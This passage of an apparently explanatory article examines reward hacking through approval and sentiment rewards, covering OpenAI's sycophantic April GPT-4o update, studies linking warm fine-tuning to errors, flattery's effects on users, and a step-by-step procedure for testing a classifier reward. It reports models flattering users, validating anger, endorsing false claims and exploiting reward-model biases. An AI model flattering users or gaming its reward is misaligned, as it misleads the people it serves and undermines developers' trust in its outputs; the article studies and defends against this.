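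An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the reference model flatters the owner of a bad business idea 10% of the time and is frank otherwise. The primary reward scores the frank answer 1 point higher, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer has a net advantage of 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. With β at 0.2, the optimal policy flatters the owner 1.5% of the time when w is 0.2, 23% when w is 0.4 and 58% when w is 0.5, even though the primary reward still favours the frank answer.

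OpenAI presumably trained a model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because during reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers that no user has rated, but OpenAI has not explained this step. Like the MIT group's rewards from users' replies, the ratings depend on the question and partly on whether the answer worked. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user whose code still crashes may press it however cheerful the reply was.

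Generic praise such as "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey" can raise user approval, like a sentiment score, without helping anyone. The two rewards differ when the user is angry or afraid. OpenAI reports that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. A positive-sentiment reward should discourage much of this, because angry and gloomy text scores badly, but an approval reward can encourage it, because somebody who is furious with a colleague may like an equally angry answer. The April case is therefore good evidence about rewarding approval, but only indirect evidence about rewarding a cheerful tone.

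### The checks before release

OpenAI had several checks in place. The table summarises the ones that bore on the chatbot's manner.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts, on subjects from mathematics to personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model |
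| Expert testers | Impressions from talking with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

Fortune quotes OpenAI's written guidelines for its models as stating that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", but none of the evaluations that could delay a release measured sycophancy. Safety evaluations could delay a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users.

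OpenAI released the model despite testers' concerns because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against excessive praise because it counted thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that the new reward had trained the model to raise. Researchers who used Perspective for both training and evaluation had the same problem.

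OpenAI's account of the testers' warning differs somewhat from its employees' account. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel before the release to discuss the model's sycophancy. That team found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Employees also told the newspaper that people in the test were more likely to come back to this version daily, a measure that had become important to the company.

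### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback and to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional early-testing phase and said it would announce subtle updates as well as large ones.

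Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also too flattering, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written publicly that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic.

The best evidence of a later improvement is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025). OpenAI scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages that could elicit flattery, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests on real conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

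These are large reductions, and the second measurement has the advantage of using ordinary traffic. But OpenAI does not state whether it measured the results with the same scorer that supplied the reward. The comparison is also with the GPT-4o of that summer, not the version withdrawn in April. Some users told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, which is less direct evidence that the model had really changed.

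In an October 2025 addendum to the system card, OpenAI also introduced new evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. Its May account had listed that subject as research not yet part of the release process. The commercial incentive remained, however. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that the message linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

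### Training models to sound warm

The April update changed several things at once, so it cannot show what a pleasant tone does by itself. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of tone in five models, from an 8-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping each answer's meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned the five models to imitate the rewritten answers. This training used no reward, so the models had no score to exploit.

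The researchers measured warmth by comparing the probability GPT-2 gives a text after an opening such as "My friend said" with the probability after one such as "The stranger said". They used each model after two passes through the training data, because warmth rose little after that, and human raters confirmed that its answers seemed warmer. The test questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

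The original models got 4% to 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increases in medicine (8.6 points) and common misconceptions (8.4). The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence about the user to the questions.

| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
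|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) repeats it. The whole range is above the average for any of the four tasks when the question is asked on its own, and it probably comes from particular models and the harder conditions. The averages are a better guide to the usual effect.

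The university published two models' answers to a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the idea. The warm model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", then wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support this. Its opening is generic positive language that would fit any historical question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn to combine warmth with inaccuracy from people, who often soften or avoid the truth to be kind.

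Damage to the models' general abilities does not seem to explain the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap to 7.0 points.

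In the most informative control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the larger models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models had error rates from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, consistently lower than the warm models'. Fine-tuning on these conversations was therefore not enough to cause the errors. However, the cold rewrites changed more than warmth. Their concise style may suit factual questions, so the comparison could overstate the harm from warmth itself.

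### Evidence that warmth need not cost accuracy

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the control that the Oxford study lacked. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and used three models with about 8 billion parameters each. They trained one version of each model on warm rewrites of the answers and another on the original answers. The table averages the models' accuracy on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

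| Test | Before fine-tuning | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the unchanged answers did as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the mismatch between long, rambling conversations and short factual questions. This is a fair objection to blaming warmth for every error after warm fine-tuning, especially in small models.

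This finding and the Oxford result can both hold if heavy fine-tuning harms small models whatever the tone, and warmth does additional harm in larger ones. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to lose other skills, while the cold versions of the larger Oxford models lost little or nothing.

Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that matched the test subjects. Training on warm answers from this set left accuracy on common misconceptions almost unchanged and kept accuracy on trivia and medicine within about three points of the starting level. But it still lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Models trained to vary their tone by subject, with firm answers to users who sought agreement and warm ones only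 for emotional support, scored 7 to 29 points higher on that test than the uniformly warm models.

Instructions can make a similar distinction without training. When the researchers told GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to always be warm, its accuracy on trivia fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, it had its best trivia score and lost about one point in mathematics. Adjusting the tone did not stop it from agreeing with users far too often, which it did in at least 89% of cases on a test of sycophancy.

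In a preliminary experiment, the closest to a classifier reward, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a reward for empathy, along with terms for length and quality. The model's empathy rose, but its factual recall and its honesty about its own beliefs fell. One run of one model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the other cases of rewarded tone.

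They also checked the Oxford study's measure of warmth against people's judgements of which of two answers was more empathetic. It agreed with them in only 31% of comparisons, whereas the best automatic judge, a Google model, agreed in 80%. Friendly wording and an empathetic answer are evidently different things. (Ibrahim and colleagues used the score for warmth and had human raters confirm it, so this is not a mistake in their study.)

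Role-playing experiments also give mixed results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open models under agreeable and disagreeable personas. It found that agreeable personas made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, much more sycophantic, but had no effect or the opposite effect on others.

### How flattery affects users

A chatbot can get its facts right and still mislead people about themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. In an example quoted by The Decoder, one writer asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and GPT-4o called their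 intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return. Thumbs-up ratings from these participants would therefore have rewarded the agreeable chatbot, even though it left them less willing to apologise.

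One experiment varied tone separately from content. Participants read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. The supportive replies changed people's judgements, but the warm style had no significant effect on them. The harm came from undeserved approval, which a chatbot can express in neutral prose, so a classifier that measures only tone would miss much of it.

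Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The difference between the two groups may therefore come partly from the critical chatbot persuading people they were wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) has a control group and gives this reading some support. Conversations with an ordinary chatbot moved people modestly away from their initial leaning, while conversations with a more sycophantic one had no clear effect, so flattery mainly deprived people of a useful correction.

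Users may not want more flattery than they already get. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed everyday tasks with one of four versions of a chatbot. They gave the objective version lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than the other three, but rated the two sycophantic versions no better than the ordinary one. A reward based on such ratings would penalise bluntness more reliably than it would reward extra praise.

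Users disagree about ChatGPT's excessive praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' online discussions, found that some users could no longer trust the chatbot's opinion of their work, and some lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. Others valued the validation and used the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy.

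## How to test a classifier reward against its goal

OpenAI released the April update despite its testers' doubts, relying on a test that counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the reward. A developer who trains on a classifier's score can avoid this mistake by deciding in advance what would count as failure and measuring it without the classifier. The procedure below combines methods from separate studies, so there is evidence for each step but not for the whole sequence.

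The steps use an invented example. An online electronics shop wants its support bot to solve customers' problems. The shop plans to train the bot using the log-odds from a sentiment classifier as the reward, and the classifier scores only the bot's reply.

### Writing the goal down

The developer first states the goal in a sentence that somebody could check against a real conversation. For the shop, the goal might be that the bot solves the customer's problem, or explains why the shop can't solve it and what the customer can do next. The second part covers requests the shop has to refuse.

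In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks answers differently from the true objective. To check for this, the developer needs answers whose correct order is beyond dispute. Good answers that sound negative are the most useful. The shop might write a refusal, a piece of bad news and a correction, and pair each with an empty reply to the same customer. The log-odds in the table are invented.

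| Customer's problem | Good answer | Log-odds | Empty answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a refund after the deadline | "We can't refund this, because the 30-day limit has passed. The warranty still covers the fault, and the claim form is on your order page." | −2 | "Thank you so much for reaching out! We truly value you." | +5 |
| Parcel hasn't arrived | "The courier has lost your parcel. I've ordered a replacement, which will arrive on Thursday." | −3 | "We're on it! You're going to love your new headphones." | +6 |
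| Thinks the router is faulty | "The router isn't broken. The cable is in the wrong port, so move it to the yellow one." | −1 | "What a great question! You're clearly good with technology." | +5 |

The shop can find many of these in its own archive. It can run the classifier over replies that its human agents wrote in conversations that ended well, then read the hundred with the lowest scores, which takes an afternoon. The archive covers only problems that customers have already had. Agents also sometimes mark a case as solved too early, so someone who knows the products should check each reply.

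### Pairs of good and empty answers

Scoring existing texts requires no training and takes minutes. For each pair of answers, one substantive and one empty, the developer records which scores higher and by how much. If the empty answer usually scores higher, the reward is a poor match for the goal, and the size of the gap shows how strong the KL penalty would have to be to compensate.

Suppose the empty answer scores Δ points higher than the good one, and the developer will accept at most ε empty answers for every good one. Rearranging the earlier formula for the ratio between two answers gives

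β ≥ Δ / log( ε ρ_good / ρ_empty )

where ρ_good and ρ_empty are the reference model's probabilities for the two answers. (The formula applies only if the reference model already stays within the limit.) For the router question, Δ is 6. If the reference model gives the correction half the time and the compliment once in a thousand replies, keeping compliments to one per hundred corrections requires a β of at least 3.7. At that strength, a reply that scores a full point higher than another becomes only 1.3 times as common relative to it, so training would barely change the bot. At β = 1 the optimal policy would pay about eight compliments for every ten corrections.

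Handwritten pairs differ in many ways at once, so testing on them doesn't show which feature the classifier responds to. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, isolated one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite an answer to add flattery, vagueness, jargon, length or list formatting, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites so that any quirks of the rewriter would appear in both. Using three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature, they found that preference models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Retraining the models on extra pairs that marked the altered answer as worse reduced this only to 32.5%.

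Their results on flattery suggest that developers should choose judges carefully. People and the study's four preference models preferred the flattering answer about half the time, while three commercial chat models acting as judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. Those chat models are now old, but a developer who wants to replace human judges with a language model should first check it on pairs like these. Human judges probably need a more specific question, since people picked flattery so often when asked for a general preference.

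### Answers attached to the wrong prompts

An answer that solves one customer's problem should lose most of its value when paired with another customer's question. The developer can therefore score each answer with its own prompt and with several random ones, and check whether the score drops.

The drop is exactly zero for the shop's classifier because it never receives the prompt. A classifier that scores the whole conversation, like the one in the classroom exercise, has to be tested. Its scores will change with the prompt even if it ignores how well the answer fits. For example, if the score were the tone of the prompt plus the tone of the answer, swapping prompts at random would raise some scores and lower others, and the average drop would be about zero. A clear average drop is evidence that the classifier responds to how well the answer fits.

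Good preference models pass this test easily. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) used six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to score answers under their own prompt and four random ones. The average score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations under a wrong prompt, and answers scored highest under their own prompt in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. A fixed reply, "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help," scored highest under the original prompt only 19% to 21% of the time, as it should for a text that fits every prompt equally.

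A reward that passes this test is not necessarily a good one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used nine models to pick the best 30% of a large pool of answers, and the model with the biggest drop under wrong prompts did not pick the most helpful set. Small formatting details can also change the result. Removing the marker that ends a text shrank the drop by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations for four models, so the developer should score texts in exactly the format that training will use.

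### Negation, sarcasm and identity terms

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for finding specific weaknesses in language software. A tester writes templates such as "I didn't love the {thing}", and software fills the slots with words like "food", "flight" or "service" to produce hundreds of cases. Some cases have a known correct label. Others pair a text with an edited version. Some edits, such as replacing one city name with another, should leave the score unchanged. Others should move it only in one direction, if at all. For example, adding an insult to a review should not make its score more positive.

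"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" tested commercial sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and two open models trained on film reviews. Google's service failed 76.4% of the simple negations. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", Microsoft's and Amazon's services failed every time and Google's failed 90.4% of the time, while one of the open models, a version of RoBERTa, failed only 7.2%. But the RoBERTa model labelled 81.8% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian", positive or negative. Mislabelling neutral sentences may be the worse weakness for a support bot, because much of what a good agent writes is neutral, and a classifier trained only on strong opinions may reward or punish it more or less at random.

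The services have surely changed since 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but a developer can rerun the tests with little effort. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who had CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. The shop should add sentences that use a negative word to give good news, such as "We won't charge you for the repair."

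CheckList's list of abilities to test doesn't include sarcasm. Sarcasm matters a lot when the classifier scores customers' messages, but little when it scores the bot's replies, which are rarely sarcastic. "Great, another week without a phone" is a complaint, and a classifier that misses the sarcasm would reward the bot for causing the complaint. The shop will have to collect such messages from its own records and have two people agree on each label.

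*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests toxicity classifiers on 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, chosen partly through interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless case closely resembles a hateful one. Perspective was right on 98.6% of the most explicit hateful statements, but on only 54.0% of positive statements such as "I love" followed by the name of a group, 15.6% of sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it, and 3.8% of sentences such as "No immigrant deserves to die". Another commercial service, SiftNinja, was right on 96.2% of those last sentences but recognised only 7.9% of the explicit hate. A classifier that flags almost nothing will do well on harmless text, so the developer needs to test on both harmless and hateful text.

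The shop can make its own test cases by changing one word in a good reply. For example, a reply about headphones that fit over a hijab should score the same as one about headphones that fit over a hat. Röttger and colleagues left out cases that depend on the surrounding conversation, and also humour, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Their cases are all in English, but *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten other languages.

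### An audit of a preference model

A developer who has the human labels for a reward model can compare its scores with them in bulk. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL*, a paper at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They used Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, which has 160,800 pairs of texts. In each pair, a person chose one text and rejected the other. They audited two small preference models (435 million parameters each) from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The older model was trained on three other datasets, and the newer one on those plus Anthropic's, so comparing the two shows what Anthropic's data changed.

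GPT-4 Turbo labelled every text for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the goals of the training. The other 17 were side features that a model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted a regression:

r(t) = α + Σ β_k f_k(t) + error

r(t) is the model's score for text t, and f_k(t) is 1 if the text has feature k and 0 if it doesn't. Each pair has its own constant α, which removes the effect of the prompt that both texts share. The coefficient β_k estimates how many points feature k adds to a text's score when the other features stay the same. It is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.

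The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in the older model and 2.09 in the newer one. By the usual formula for preference models, an advantage of 2.09 points corresponds to an 89% predicted probability that people will pick the harmless text. So training had the intended effect on harmlessness. But positive sentiment, which nobody had set as a goal, was also among the five features with the strongest effect on the reward.

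The newer model gave the higher score to the rejected text in 26% of pairs, down from 43% for the older model. In 8% of all pairs, the older model agreed with the human choice and the newer one didn't. Not all of the 26% should be counted as the model's errors. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither text in 73% of pairs. The labels supported the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both models agreed with it, but in only 34% of those where both disagreed. Some of the human choices were probably careless or nearly random. The language models might also share a bias, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

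To test the effect of tone, Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the human choices was 71% on the rewritten pairs, compared with 74% on the whole collection. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the preferred text became less positive, the odds that the model would switch to the wrong text were 1.13 times as high. When the rejected text became more positive, they were 1.12 times as high. (The paper's own sentence about the second figure refers to the chosen text, but its definitions make it the rejected one.)

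The paper is therefore right that positive rewriting makes misranking worse, but the effect is small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, odds 1.13 times as high raise that share to 11.2%. The sampling error on some 1,600 pairs is about two percentage points, nearly as large as the drop in agreement. Training can still turn a small, consistent bonus for cheerfulness into a large change in the answers, because every cheerful answer gets the bonus.

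The shop could run the same regression on a thousand replies, labelled for whether they solve the problem, apologise or compliment the customer. If compliments have a large coefficient and solutions have one near zero, the classifier measures the wrong thing. Labelling the replies takes a few thousand calls to a language model. The result depends on that model's labels, which Revel and colleagues found to be unstable for some features, and the test covers only the features that somebody thought to list.

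### Searching for failures nobody has listed

Several groups have recently automated the search for unknown failures, mostly in preference models. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give a language model sample answers with their scores, and it proposes features that might explain the high scores. Other models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and the preference model and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compare the versions. A feature counts as a bias if the preference model scores answers higher with it and the judge usually prefers them without it. The language model then proposes variations on the most promising features, and the cycle repeats.

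The researchers searched a leading open preference model on 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten held up on fresh prompts for both the preference model and the judge. One candidate was ending an answer with "Hope this helps!", which would fit almost any prompt. The search also led them to a more serious problem. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details raised an answer's score by 2.5 points on average, though the judge preferred the embellished version only 16% of the time.

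The first round of the search can only propose features that already occur in some of the sample answers, though later rounds can reach others by varying them. For example, two rounds of variation on a proposal about typing errors led to the discovery that the preference model often scored answers higher when they had extra spaces between words. When the researchers planted artificial biases, the first round found them most reliably if the feature appeared in a moderate share of samples. The shop's untrained bot almost never gives empty compliments, so a search of its ordinary replies could miss the failure that matters most. The shop should add some replies from a bot instructed to be effusive, or from a short trial run with a weak penalty. The search can also find biases that a policy may never learn, such as the one for extra spaces, which a chatbot would seldom produce on its own. The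 judge accounted for most of the cost, which limited the researchers to a single family of preference models.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, avoid the need to guess at features by steering the text with the reward itself. To find good answers with unfairly low scores, they take a model that reliably writes good answers and let it propose several likely next tokens. From these they pick the token that minimises

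r(x, y + token) − α log π(token | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer so far and π is the writing model. The first term pushes the score down, and the second, weighted by α, keeps the text fluent. A mirrored version uses a model that writes bad answers and pushes the score up. Random edits, and edits aimed at a list of suspected features, found bad answers with high scores but failed to find good answers with low ones. The shop should care about this second kind, since an honest refusal is a good answer with a low score.

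Pathmanathan and Huang then retrained the preference model with about 5% extra data from these failures. Across two collections, this improved its resistance to padding, repetition, misspelling and capital letters by 35% to 45% on average, without making it worse on ordinary pairs. The search depends on the writing model not turning a good answer into a bad one, or the reverse. The researchers checked this with another language model, and a careful shop would also have its own agents check a sample.

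Small searches can also find exploits. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used just 50 pairs of answers to identify six likely exploits in one preference model, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding wording. Retraining on examples of such exploits made three preference models harder to exploit and largely preserved their general ability. Models that rank high on leaderboards need this work too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five preference models, most of them near the top of the field, still had known biases towards long, overconfident or flattering answers, and also favoured the styles of particular language models.

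### Watching the training run

The empty answer scores at least six points higher in all three of the shop's pairs, which is evidence against the reward. Suppose the shop trains the bot with this reward anyway, using a strong penalty. It saves copies of the bot, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and has each one answer the same thousand customer questions, none of which it uses in training.

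Testers should plot the reward against KL divergence. A smooth rise in reward is normal and isn't evidence of quality. A sharp rise with almost no change in KL is suspicious because it may come from a few answers with very high scores, so testers should also plot the top 1% of rewards and read those answers.

A second classifier that the reward doesn't use can provide an independent check, as in *Dr. Post-Training*, but it helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Another sentiment classifier trained on reviews would probably give the same compliments high scores. A model that predicts from the shop's records whether a customer will have to write again would be more informative, though it is also a proxy. If the shop keeps choosing settings by the second score, it will gradually optimize the chatbot for that score too.

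Counting stock phrases takes little effort. The shop can start with a list ("we truly value you", "great question") and add any sentence that turns up word for word in replies to unrelated questions. If 2% of a thousand replies contain a stock phrase, the margin of error is about one point, so a rise to 5% is very unlikely to be chance. The shop should count each kind of request separately, because praise varies widely with the subject. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found unearned praise in 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers on moral questions but in about 1% of its answers on economics. On moral questions, the figures for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were 54% and 68%. Most of the praise was for what the user had written, such as calling it a strong, nuanced answer. A phrase list or a generic measure of sentiment could easily miss praise worded to fit the occasion.

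Diversity and relevance need separate measurements, because a bot can give the same useful answer to everyone who asks about late parcels. For diversity, the shop can track the share of replies that end with the same sentence as another reply, and compare that share with the untrained bot's. For relevance, it can apply the wrong-prompt test to the bot instead of the classifier. A preference model scores each reply under its own question and four random ones, and the shop records how often the reply scores highest under its own question.

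Suppose the real question wins 95% of the time for the untrained bot. For a completely generic reply it should win about 20% of the time. If a share g of the replies has become generic, the overall rate is roughly

0.95 (1 − g) + 0.20 g

A fall from 95% to 80% would suggest that one reply in five is unrelated to its question. The measure misses padding, because a good answer followed by "You are valued" still matches its question. The phrase count should catch that.

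### Human comparisons about the goal

These are all still automatic scores. At several checkpoints, people should compare the trained bot's reply with the untrained bot's reply to the same customer, in random order and without knowing which is which. They should judge which reply is more likely to solve the customer's problem, since that is the written goal. Asking which reply is better or friendlier would let tone influence their judgment again. The judges need to know the products well enough to tell whether the cable belongs in the yellow port. They should also have supplied no training data, unlike the judges who preferred OpenAI's human-trained model 77% of the time.

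The margin of error at 95% confidence for a share p from n comparisons is

1.96 √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p near one half and 400 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.025, or about 4.9 points. A result of 53% is therefore compatible with no difference, but 58% is not. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons, or 1,600. Ties carry little information, so the 400 should count only pairs in which the judge had a preference.

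A purely random sample contains few of the highest-scoring replies, which are where a flawed reward does most of its damage. (DeepMind's raters found the same with toxicity scores, where the highest ones were often false positives after detoxification.) The shop can take 200 of its 400 comparisons from the tenth of replies with the highest reward and 200 from the rest. The overall result is then

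p = 0.1 × p_top + 0.9 × p_rest

Its margin of error grows from 4.9 to about 6.3 points, but the margin for the top tenth shrinks to about 7 points, compared with more than 15 with only 40 comparisons from that group.

The table gives invented results for the shop's run. The last two columns show how often the judges preferred the trained bot.

| Checkpoint | Average reward | KL (nats) | Replies with stock phrases | Real question wins | All replies | Top tenth by reward |
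|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.2 | 0 | 2% | 95% | – | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 5% | 95% | 58% | 56% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 9 | 15% | 92% | 57% | 41% |
| 3 | 3.9 | 16 | 40% | 80% | 45% | 24% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 25 | 75% | 50% | 30% | 10% |

Someone who looked only at the reward would ship the fourth checkpoint. At the second checkpoint, the overall human result and the relevance measure still look fine, but the top tenth of replies have already turned bad, and they show the kind of reply that further training is leading to.

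Testing four checkpoints takes 1,600 comparisons. At the $1.65 per example that Wu and colleagues paid, that is about $2,600, or $7,900 with three judges per pair, and judges who know the product will cost more. With four results, there is also about a 19% chance that at least one falls outside its margin of error by luck, so the shop should repeat a surprising measurement before acting on it.

Judges can't know what the customer did next. A live test can partly measure this by counting how many customers write again about the same problem within a week. If 20% of customers normally write again, the shop needs about 6,300 conversations with each version of the bot to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of two percentage points. Customers who give up in disgust don't write again either, so the test counts them as successes. The shop should therefore phone a few of the customers who didn't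 write again.

### When to stop or change the reward

The shop should write its rule before training starts, when nobody has a promising curve to defend. One workable rule is to keep the checkpoint that the judges prefer most on the goal, provided it beats the untrained bot by more than the margin of error. Training stops when the reward has risen at two successive checkpoints and the judges' preference has not. It stops immediately if the judges prefer the untrained bot on the top tenth of replies by more than the margin of error, or if the people who know the product best object to the bot's manner, even if they can't yet say why. Under this rule, the shop stops at the second checkpoint and goes back to the first.

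Stopping early is enough when the reward is roughly right and the training went too far. The shop should change the reward if empty answers beat good ones in most of the fixed pairs, or if no checkpoint beats the untrained bot. It could ask its own agents to compare replies by which one solves the problem, then train a preference model on those comparisons. It could also keep the sentiment classifier and add a second reward for solved problems, but then it has to run the tests on the combined reward, since the weights determine which reward dominates.

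Often the classifier is more useful outside the reward. As a filter, it blocks replies that score below a threshold and treats all the others alike, so the bot gains nothing by making an acceptable reply more cheerful or inoffensive. The possible distortion is also small, since a filter that lets through 98% of replies can make any reply at most about 1.02 times as common as before. This suits a toxicity classifier on a bot that is already polite, provided that blocked replies go to a human agent, since many of those replies will be harmless.

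The threshold has to be set on the shop's own conversations. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose thresholds that kept 30% of one set of answers. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of a similar set, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of a different collection.

A classifier used as a monitor scores conversations without affecting the replies or the training. The shop could run its sentiment classifier on customers' messages, pass the angriest conversations to a human agent, and investigate any week when the average score falls. If the shop later trained the bot on that average, the bot could raise it by charming customers without fixing their routers.
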